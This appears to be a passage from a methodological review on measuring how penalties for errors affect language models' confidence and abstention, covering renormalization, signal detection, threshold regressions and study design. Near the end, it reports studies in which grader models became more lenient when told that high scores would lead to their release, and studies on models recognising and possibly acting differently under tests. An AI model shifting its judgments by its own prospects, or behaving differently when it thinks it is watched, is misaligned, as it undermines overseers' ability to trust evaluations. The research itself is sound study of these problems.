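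### How an abstain option takes probability from the answers

When confidence is measured from token probabilities, adding an abstain option can change the measurement even when the model still answers. The probabilities of all the options sum to 1, so any probability the new option receives comes from the others. Suppose a model gives the four drugs in the warfarin question probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The researcher then adds "I don't know", which receives 0.40. If nothing else changes, the four drugs now have 0.42, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03. Confidence in nitrofurantoin seems to have fallen by 0.28, although its probability relative to the other drugs is the same as before.

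Dividing by the probability that remains for the real options repairs this:

$$p(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(\text{abstain})}$$

For nitrofurantoin, 0.42/0.60 is 0.70 again. This division is called renormalization, and the correction can be large. When Gemma 3 27B could abstain in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, its best real option had an average probability of 0.37 and the abstain option 0.25. Dividing 0.37 by the remaining 0.75 gives about 0.49, which is much closer to the model's 55% accuracy when it had to answer.

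Renormalization restores the original confidence only if adding the abstain option doesn't change the real options' relative probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by comparing the renormalized probabilities with those from forced answers. Gemma's forced choice was still the most probable real option 78% of the time when it answered, but only 67% of the time when it abstained. The figures were 92% and 67% for DeepSeek, and 90% and 77% for Qwen. So in about a quarter to a third of these models' abstentions, the answer they withheld was probably different from their forced choice.

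Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model reconsiders the options when its confidence is low. A simpler explanation is that when a model is unsure, its top options have similar probabilities, so a small change in the prompt is enough to reverse their order. Either way, a study of confidence shifts has to track the same option in both runs. A shift that remains after renormalization may still come from the wording of the abstain option rather than from the stakes.

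Confidence measured in a run where the model can abstain may also look like an excellent predictor of abstention simply because a high probability of abstaining leaves little for the real options. In the experiment with stated thresholds, GPT-4o's abstention had a correlation of −0.69 with its confidence from the forced run and −0.91 with the highest probability of any real option in the run where it could abstain. The second correlation is partly a result of this arithmetic.

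Whether to renormalize depends on what the abstain option means. "I don't know" makes no claim about the drugs, so its probability should be removed before measuring the model's confidence in them. "None of the listed drugs" is a possible answer, so its probability belongs in the total. Removing it would give the model's confidence in nitrofurantoin assuming that one of the four drugs is right. The same distinction applies to the larger sets of plausible answers that Machcha and colleagues found after adding an abstain option. Verbal confidence cannot be corrected this way, because a single stated figure doesn't show how much the abstain option lowered it.

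In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic questions in which the premises made a conclusion either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The models chose a meaningless option, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", almost as often. When the researchers removed the option again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

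Ling and colleagues conclude that this abstention is an artefact of the extra option rather than genuine uncertainty, but their figures support a weaker claim. Without the option, the models got about 79% of all the questions right but 66% of the ones they had abstained on, so those questions were harder for them than average. At 66% accuracy, abstaining would also be justified if the penalty for a wrong answer were 2 or more, though the prompt stated no penalty.

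The models may not have been abstaining. In logic problems, "unknown" is often a proper answer, meaning that the premises don't settle whether a statement is true. The question sets include some problems with that answer, though Ling and colleagues left them out of the main test. When they asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", the models cited the question rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. One model that picked "Cerulean" explained that it could not determine the truth value from the premises. These replies are more consistent with a mistake about the premises than with a decision to withhold an answer. On ordinary four-option questions, where "Unknown" has no such meaning, the models chose it at most 7.4% of the time.

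An automated reader judged that 40.6% of the written reasoning behind these choices had reached the correct answer, so a wrong conclusion about the premises can't explain all of them. But an experimenter who counts every "Unknown" as low confidence would still mix at least two kinds of response.

### Less certain or more cautious?

A count of abstentions avoids the problem of missing confidence readings, but it does not show why a model abstained. In the ten-question example, abstentions could rise from six to eight because the threshold rose from 0.8 to 0.9, or because confidence fell by 0.10 on every question while the threshold stayed at 0.8. The model answers the same two questions in both cases.

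Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, separates some of the possible causes. Let $H$ be the share of would-be wrong answers that a model withholds, and $F$ the share of would-be right answers that it withholds. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity $d'$ and criterion $c$ are then

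$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Sensitivity measures how well a model's abstentions distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. The criterion measures how readily the model abstains in general, and here a negative value means it abstains more readily. In the table, three different changes each raise a model's abstention rate from 50% to about 65%.

| Case | Would-be wrong answers | $H$ | $F$ | Abstention rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
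|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.68 | 0 |
| More cautious | 50% | 92% | 39% | 66% | 1.68 | −0.56 |
| Harder questions | 75% | 80% | 20% | 65% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Worse at spotting its errors | 50% | 70% | 60% | 65% | 0.27 | −0.39 |

Researchers can calculate $H$ and $F$ only by forcing the model to answer, because they need to know which of the withheld answers would have been wrong. Even then, the theory cannot distinguish between the two explanations for the eight abstentions, a uniform drop in confidence and a higher threshold. The model withholds the same answers in both cases, so $H$, $F$ and sensitivity are identical, and so is the change in criterion. To tell the explanations apart, researchers also need confidence readings from forced answers.

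Wagner found that a prompt can make a model challenge many more questions even though it only weakly distinguishes those with false assumptions from those without. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never challenged the assumptions in 240 Reddit questions. When the prompt asked it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that did not. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.47, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, close to the 0.65 the model reached when asked directly to check the assumptions. Wagner concludes that the instruction changed the model's threshold for challenging a question, not its knowledge. When a detector trained on internal activations chose which questions received the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the questions with a false assumption and 14% of the others, for a sensitivity of 0.88.

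### Sensitivity and criterion in recent models

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of recent models. It tested 17 models as agents that use software tools to carry out tasks such as booking travel. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other, which differs by a single detail, such as a missing tool or contradictory instructions. The signal to detect is therefore a task that calls for abstention, and forced answers aren't needed.

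GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73), but Opus was more ready to abstain (its criterion was 0.01, against 0.47 for GPT-5.5). Opus correctly handled 79% of the tasks that called for abstention, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5. It correctly handled 76% of the tasks that the agent should carry out, compared with 87% for GPT-5.5. If a test had contained only tasks that called for abstention, Opus's greater readiness to abstain would have looked like better judgement.

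Liu and colleagues then added either a mild or a strong instruction to the prompt. The mild one was a sentence that permitted the model to decline or ask a question, and the strong one was a policy that told it what to check before acting.

| Model | Prompt | $d'$ | $c$ | Wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 1.73 | 0.01 | 19% |
| | Mild | 1.79 | −0.34 | 29% |
| | Strong | 1.77 | −0.65 | 41% |
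| Gemini 3 Flash | Original | 1.49 | 0.85 | 5% |
| | Mild | 1.72 | 0.42 | 10% |
| | Strong | 1.90 | 0.24 | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Original | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8% |
| | Mild | 1.35 | 0.38 | 15% |
| | Strong | 1.80 | 0.40 | 10% |

For Opus, both prompts changed the criterion and left sensitivity about the same. The strong prompt also raised the sensitivity of the other two models, perhaps because Liu and colleagues wrote it with the benchmark's categories in mind, so it indicated which problems to look for. A prompt about high stakes could also raise sensitivity if it mentions what might go wrong. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) similarly reports that system prompts changed models' overall readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

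The results also depend on what counts as an abstention. Agents sometimes took no critical action but never told the user that they had stopped. Liu and colleagues counted this as a failure, since the user learns nothing from it. Under that rule, Kimi K2.5 correctly handled 52% of the tasks that called for abstention and ranked 13th of the 17 models. If silence counts as abstaining, its score rises to 91%, the highest of any model. Counting silence as abstention may be better for studying safety, because nothing irreversible happened. But silence is hard to interpret in a study of confidence under either rule, because the agent may have failed to finish the task.

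A model's apparent criterion may also be a preference for a particular word. Dong, Hu and colleagues (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026) asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored how much each tool would help, from −3 to +3. The criterion was the score at which a model said "yes" half the time, so a positive value meant reluctance to act. (In *AgentAbstain*, a positive value means a bias towards acting.) Most models whose criterion could be estimated reliably seemed reluctant to act.

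Dong and colleagues then reversed the question for 16 models, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. A preference for answering "no" makes a model seem reluctant to act under the first wording and ready to act under the second. If the criterion is +3.5 with the first wording and −2.5 with the second, the real threshold is half their sum, or 0.5, and the preference for "no" is half their difference, or 3. In four models, including three versions of Qwen3.5, the preference was between 3 and 4 and the threshold was within 1 of zero, so their apparent caution was mostly a preference for "no". The other twelve remained reluctant after the correction. A study of abstention could have the same problem if the abstain option always has the same label and position.

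The criterion also depends on the choice of questions, because $c$ measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two kinds of case. If a researcher replaces some of the cases with more obvious ones, the midpoint moves and $c$ changes, even though the model behaves as before. Comparing a model's criterion on medical questions with its criterion on film trivia would therefore provide little evidence about its caution.

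The formula for sensitivity, $d'$, assumes that the evidence varies equally in the two kinds of case. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the average token probability of an answer as the evidence that it was right. The assumption failed in all 42 combinations of model, question set and sampling temperature (which controls how random the choice of tokens is). When it fails, moving the threshold alone can change $d'$. For example, suppose that $z(H) = 1 + 0.6\,z(F)$. A strict threshold with $F = 0.20$ then gives $H = 0.69$ and a $d'$ of 1.34, while a loose one with $F = 0.50$ gives $H = 0.84$ and a $d'$ of 1.00. A researcher who raised the penalty and calculated $d'$ each time could therefore report a loss of discrimination when only the threshold had moved.

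More elaborate formulas allow for unequal variation, but they can be unreliable. On Cacioli's fitted measure, Mistral 7B scored higher than Llama 3 8B at separating right answers from wrong ones (1.97 against 1.39). Llama scored higher on AUROC (0.77 against 0.71), which needs no assumption about the shape of the evidence. For a study of stakes, the AUROC of confidence readings from forced answers seems the safer measure of discrimination, as long as the sampling temperature stays the same. When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 while accuracy fell, so a temperature difference between two conditions could look like an effect of the stakes.

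## How can one experiment separate stakes, confidence and abstention?

To distinguish lower confidence from a higher threshold for answering, a researcher needs to force the model to answer at both low and high stakes, and separately let it abstain at both. Kumaran et al. and Moon forced models to answer, recorded their confidence, and separately let them abstain on the same questions. But they did not vary the stakes when they forced answers, so their results cannot show whether stakes change confidence. Wang et al. recorded confidence at every penalty, but in replies where the model could also abstain. No published study seems to have forced answers at several penalties, allowed abstention at the same penalties, and tested how confidence responds to evidence at each. A design that does all three is therefore a proposal, although most of its parts come from published experiments.

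### Six conversations per question

Each question appears in six separate conversations, three with a low penalty for errors (such as 1) and three with a high penalty (such as 10).

| Step, at each penalty | What the prompt contains | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | The question and the penalty; the model must answer | Answer and confidence |
| Free choice | The question and the penalty; the model may say "I don't know" | Answer or abstention |
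| Forced answer with evidence | The question, the penalty and new evidence; the model must answer | Answer and confidence |

To force an answer, Moon used a rule from Kalai and colleagues that tells the model never to abstain and counts abstention as incorrect. The rule works at any penalty. For example, if a wrong answer and an abstention both lose 10 points, any answer with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

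If the researcher tracks confidence in the answer the model chose in the low-stakes run, that confidence would appear to drop at high stakes even if the stakes have no effect. Suppose a model gives one drug a confidence of 0.60 and another 0.40, and the drug in the lead changes at random from run to run. The drug it picks at low stakes has a confidence of 0.60 in that run but averages 0.50 at high stakes, an apparent drop of 0.10. Choosing the answer in an extra run that doesn't mention stakes avoids this, because the chosen drug then averages 0.50 at both low and high stakes.

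The evidence should have a known strength, such as a verdict from the pharmacy student who approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The researcher knows the right answers and can generate the student's verdicts at exactly those rates, which makes the prompt's description of the student true. An approval should then raise the log-odds of the model's confidence by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, and an objection should lower them by the same amount.

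The evidence step also checks that the confidence measure can move. In Moon's experiments, 8 of the 12 model versions stated a confidence of 0.9 or higher for at least 93% of their forced answers, although no version got more than 61% right. A model that nearly always reports 95% will show almost no shift when the stakes rise, even if its beliefs change. If the student's verdicts shift the model's confidence by roughly the right amount and the penalty doesn't shift it, an unresponsive measure is unlikely to be the reason.

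### What the comparisons estimate

Subtracting low-stakes from high-stakes confidence in the forced runs without evidence gives the shift from stakes alone, which should be near zero. Researchers can test this by fixing a margin in advance, for example 0.02 in either direction, and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie inside it. A result that is not statistically significant is not enough, because a small study may be too imprecise to detect a larger shift. If the shifts on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, a 95% interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the mean with 100 questions and 0.013 with 500, so 100 questions are too few for that margin. Moon used a similar rule for abstention, deciding before grading any replies to treat the response to a higher threshold as practically absent only if the interval's upper limit was below 3 percentage points.

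We can tell whether a model's threshold moved by comparing its free choices at the two penalties on questions with the same forced-answer confidence. At a confidence of 0.80, an ideal model never abstains at a penalty of 1 and always abstains at 10. If a model's abstention rate on such questions rises from 10% to 70%, its threshold has moved, but its behavior changes less sharply than the ideal model's.

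The evidence shift is the model's confidence with the student's verdict minus its confidence without it, at the same penalty. The verdict is equally informative at both penalties, so the shift should be the same at both, but it has to be measured in log-odds. If a model's confidence before the verdict is 0.70 at low stakes and 0.60 at high stakes, a correct response to an approval raises it by 0.203 at low stakes and 0.257 at high stakes. The difference of 0.054 looks like an effect of stakes on how the model uses evidence, but both shifts are 1.39 in log-odds.

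Approvals and objections also need separate averages, as an invented example shows.

| Student's verdict | Low stakes | Shift in log-odds | High stakes | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.80 to 0.94 | +1.39 | 0.80 to 0.86 | +0.43 |
| Objects | 0.80 to 0.50 | −1.39 | 0.80 to 0.30 | −2.23 |

At high stakes, this model raises its confidence too little after good news and lowers it too much after bad news. The average size of the two shifts is 1.33, close to the correct 1.39, so averaging the sizes without regard to direction would hide the problem. The model's confidence before the verdict is also the same at both penalties, so an experiment without the evidence step would find no effect of stakes on confidence.

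### The threshold as a regression

With more than two penalties, a regression can summarise all the free choices. Answering is worthwhile only if the odds of being right are at least $\lambda$ to 1, so in log-odds an ideal model abstains when

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) < \ln \lambda$$

Real models change gradually from answering to abstaining, which a logistic model can describe:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta_0 + \beta_\lambda \ln \lambda + \beta_p \operatorname{logit}(p)\bigr)$$

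If the model follows the rule, only the difference between $\ln \lambda$ and $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ matters. The two coefficients should then be equal and opposite, with $\beta_\lambda$ positive, $\beta_p$ negative and $\beta_0$ zero. The larger the coefficients, the more sharply the model switches. It is equally likely to answer or abstain when

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = a + b \ln \lambda, \qquad a = \frac{\beta_0}{|\beta_p|}, \quad b = \frac{\beta_\lambda}{|\beta_p|}$$

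The model acts as if the penalty were $e^a \lambda^b$. The exponent $b$ measures how strongly the threshold responds to the stakes and should be 1, and $a$ measures extra caution and should be 0.

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a similar model with the threshold and confidence both expressed as percentages. Log-odds work better for heavy penalties because they spread out the thresholds close to 100%.

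The table gives three invented fits. The last three columns show the confidence at which each model abstains half the time.

| Model | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_\lambda$ | $\beta_p$ | $a$ | $b$ | Penalty 1 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Ignores the stakes | −1.0 | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
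| Cautious at every stake | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| Near the ideal | 0.2 | 3.8 | −4.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.904 | 0.988 |

The model whose abstention doesn't change with the stakes still abstains much more when its confidence is low. Researchers who tested only one penalty could mistake this for good judgement. But at a penalty of 100, the model almost always answers when its confidence is 0.95, and each of these answers loses 4.05 points on average if that confidence is accurate.

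The cautious model responds fully to the stakes, but it requires odds of being correct 7.4 times as high as it should before it answers. At 0.95 confidence and a penalty of 10, it abstains 94% of the time, although answering would gain 0.45 points on average. To correct this, a developer would need to lower the model's threshold by the same amount in log-odds at every penalty. This correction would not help the model that ignores the stakes, because that model's threshold needs to rise with the penalty.

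In Moon's experiment with supplied probabilities, OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was equally likely to give or withhold an answer at probabilities of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68 when the stated thresholds were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. From the lowest stated threshold to the highest, the model's own threshold moved about a quarter as far in log-odds as the stated one, so $b$ was about 0.25. Moon's summary score, on which perfect compliance scores 1, would not show this by itself, because a model with all its thresholds in the right place but a gradual response (a slope of 1) would score only 0.22.

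### Which confidence goes into the regression?

The regression should use confidence from the forced run at the same penalty as the free choice. Suppose a model's threshold never moves, but its confidence falls as the penalty rises. If the regression used confidence from the low-stakes run, $\beta_\lambda$ would include the effect of this fall in confidence, and the threshold would appear to change with the penalty. Using the matching run would bring $\beta_\lambda$ close to zero, and the forced runs would show the fall in confidence directly.

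The coefficients also depend on the scale of the confidence readings. If the readings' log-odds are all twice as large as they should be, $\beta_p$ comes out half as large, and the near-ideal model in the table appears to have a $b$ of 1.9. This matters in practice, since Kumaran and colleagues had to flatten token probabilities considerably before using them. A study can report results with calibrated confidence, to test whether the model responds correctly to its real chance of being right, and with uncalibrated confidence, to test whether it acts on the figure it reports.

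Random error has a similar effect because it shrinks $\beta_p$ relative to $\beta_\lambda$. If the true log-odds have a variance of 4 across questions and each reading has an error variance of 1, a true $b$ of 1 appears as about 1.25. Averaging four readings per question reduces the estimate to about 1.06.

### Repeated readings and intervals

Repeated readings also show how much confidence and decisions vary when nothing has changed. Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions with the same threshold in the prompt. OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on 45% of the questions, and the other three models did so on 67% to 82%. A researcher who samples one reply per penalty could mistake this variation for a response to stakes. Researchers should therefore compare the mean absolute shift from stakes with the mean absolute difference between two low-stakes readings.

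Repeated readings of the same question tend to be similar, so they don't count as independent observations. Suppose a study takes 12 readings of each of 500 questions, for 6,000 in total. If the 12 readings of each question are nearly identical, treating them as independent makes the confidence interval for an average about 3.5 times too narrow. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the standard errors in their threshold regression slightly too small.

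A bootstrap that resamples whole questions avoids the problem. The researcher draws 500 questions at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keeps every reading of each question drawn. The researcher then recalculates the shifts and regression coefficients on thousands of such samples and takes the middle 95% of the values for each as its interval. Terven and colleagues did this 10,000 times, averaging each question's scores at two thresholds before resampling. They also resampled their three training runs, since a method that works in one run may not work in another.

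### Wording, measures and reasoning

An experiment needs more than one description of the stakes, because equivalent wordings can produce very different results. Moon stated the same 0.75 threshold in two paraphrases, and average abstention was 35% with one and 10% with the other. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 high-stakes scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and education or careers, expressing the same probability as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss. Switching between the two changed the type of recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons, more often than repeating the same prompt did. Most of the changes involved expressions of uncertainty rather than reversed advice, so they could affect abstention in particular.

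Every wording should appear at both penalties, so that the wording cannot explain a difference between them. Wu and colleagues averaged their scores over three wordings of each prompt. Reporting results for each wording is also useful, because an average can hide an effect that depends on one phrase. A few wordings still do not represent all the ways of describing a danger. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models respond to assertive users, resampled its three families of prompts as well as its questions, which gave a wider interval. It uses that interval only as a sensitivity check, because three families cannot support conclusions about prompts in general.

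Recording both verbal and token-probability confidence helps explain a shift. If only verbal confidence falls, the model may just be less ready to commit to its answer, while a fall in both would make a change of belief more plausible. For answers longer than a letter, Moon measured confidence with P(True), the probability that the model chooses "True" over "False" when given the question and a proposed answer in a new conversation. Moon averaged this over both orders of the options in case the model favored one position. A study of stakes would have to repeat the penalty in the new conversation, because otherwise the penalty could not affect P(True).

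Reasoning is harder to control, because even with a length limit the model may reason for longer when the stakes are high. One solution is to have the model reason once, with no mention of the stakes, then put that same reasoning into both the low-stakes and high-stakes prompts before asking for an answer and confidence. Comparing the results with ordinary runs would show how much of a shift comes from extra reasoning.

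Tight token limits also create false abstentions. Moon tested a reasoning version of OLMo 3 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a stated threshold of 0.75, and recorded an abstention rate of 35%. That rate includes the 17% of replies that ran out of tokens before finishing, so nearly half of the recorded abstentions were unfinished replies.

### Do points in a prompt count as real stakes?

Losing points in a prompt has no consequences for a language model or anyone else. Models can still act on points, since those tested by Wu and colleagues almost always declined a gamble that they could only lose. Including that gamble in the experiment would be a simple way to check whether a model uses the points. A model that accepts it may not be using them at all, and it would then be hard to interpret an abstention rate on exam questions that doesn't change with the stakes.

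A model that passes this check might still be less careful with a patient than with a score. Points are useful if a model's response to them predicts its response to harm, which the same questions can test. The researcher adds runs that replace the penalty with a sentence about consequences, such as one saying that the father will take whichever drug the model names. The regression can then estimate the point penalty that would lead to the same rate of abstention. If a model with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ abstains half the time at a confidence of 0.97 in the father's version, it acts as if an error lost $0.97/0.03$, or about 32 points. Clinicians could judge whether that is reasonable. This estimate isn't possible for a model that ignores points, because no penalty would reproduce its behaviour.

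*Context Over Content* (2026) tested models that grade other material, using prompts that were identical except for one sentence about consequences. That sentence said either that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The prospect of release made the graders more lenient, although one might expect it to make them stricter. A study of abstention should therefore allow for the possibility that a more serious consequence makes a model *more* willing to answer.

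### What if the model recognises a test?

A model that recognises an exam question may conclude that no father is waiting for the drug, even if the prompt says one is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Their 20 possible questions included whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to affect anyone in the real world. For a model that recognises a test, doing so may be nearly the same as judging the stakes to be low.

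The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Models seem to represent the difference between testing and deployment internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model.

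There is mixed evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' activations to change their awareness of being tested. This affected safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed written remarks about being tested in open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the models' answers. These results do not necessarily conflict, because a written remark may matter less than an internal representation. Neither study examined abstention under a penalty.

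If a model is equally likely to treat the low-stakes and high-stakes prompts as tests, the effect on its confidence should mostly cancel out when the two are compared. Abstention could still change less than it would in a real situation, because a model that treats the risk as unreal may not raise its threshold for answering as much. The bias is more serious if the high-stakes story looks more like a test than the low-stakes quiz does. Researchers can check this by asking the model, in separate conversations, how likely each prompt is to come from a test, and then choosing wordings that score about the same. They could also tell the model in half of the runs that it is taking a test. If stakes have the same effect with and without that statement, test recognition is less likely to explain the results.

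### What a study should report

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, how its decisions respond to the threshold and which questions it answers, because a model can do well on one of these and fail another. Moon also recommends stating what counts as an abstention. For one model, an automated grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for a refusal in the first sentence counted 1%. An experiment on stakes needs to report slightly more than this.

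| Result | What to report | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift from stakes | Mean and mean absolute shift, for verbal and token-probability confidence, beside the difference between repeated readings | Mean near 0; mean absolute shift no larger than the repeat difference |
| Response of abstention | Abstention rate at each penalty; $a$, $b$ and $\beta_p$ | $a = 0$, $b = 1$, large negative $\beta_p$ |
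| Evidence shift | Log-odds shifts after approvals and objections, at each penalty | The known strength of the evidence, at every penalty |
| Quality of answers and decisions | Forced-answer accuracy, calibration and AUROC; points won or lost in the free choice | Points no lower than from always abstaining |
| Missing or unclear replies | Unfinished replies, refusals to state confidence, and the rule for counting abstentions | Few, and equally common at each penalty |
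| Robustness | Results for each wording; reasoning length; how test-like each prompt seems to the model; intervals from resampling questions | Similar results across wordings |
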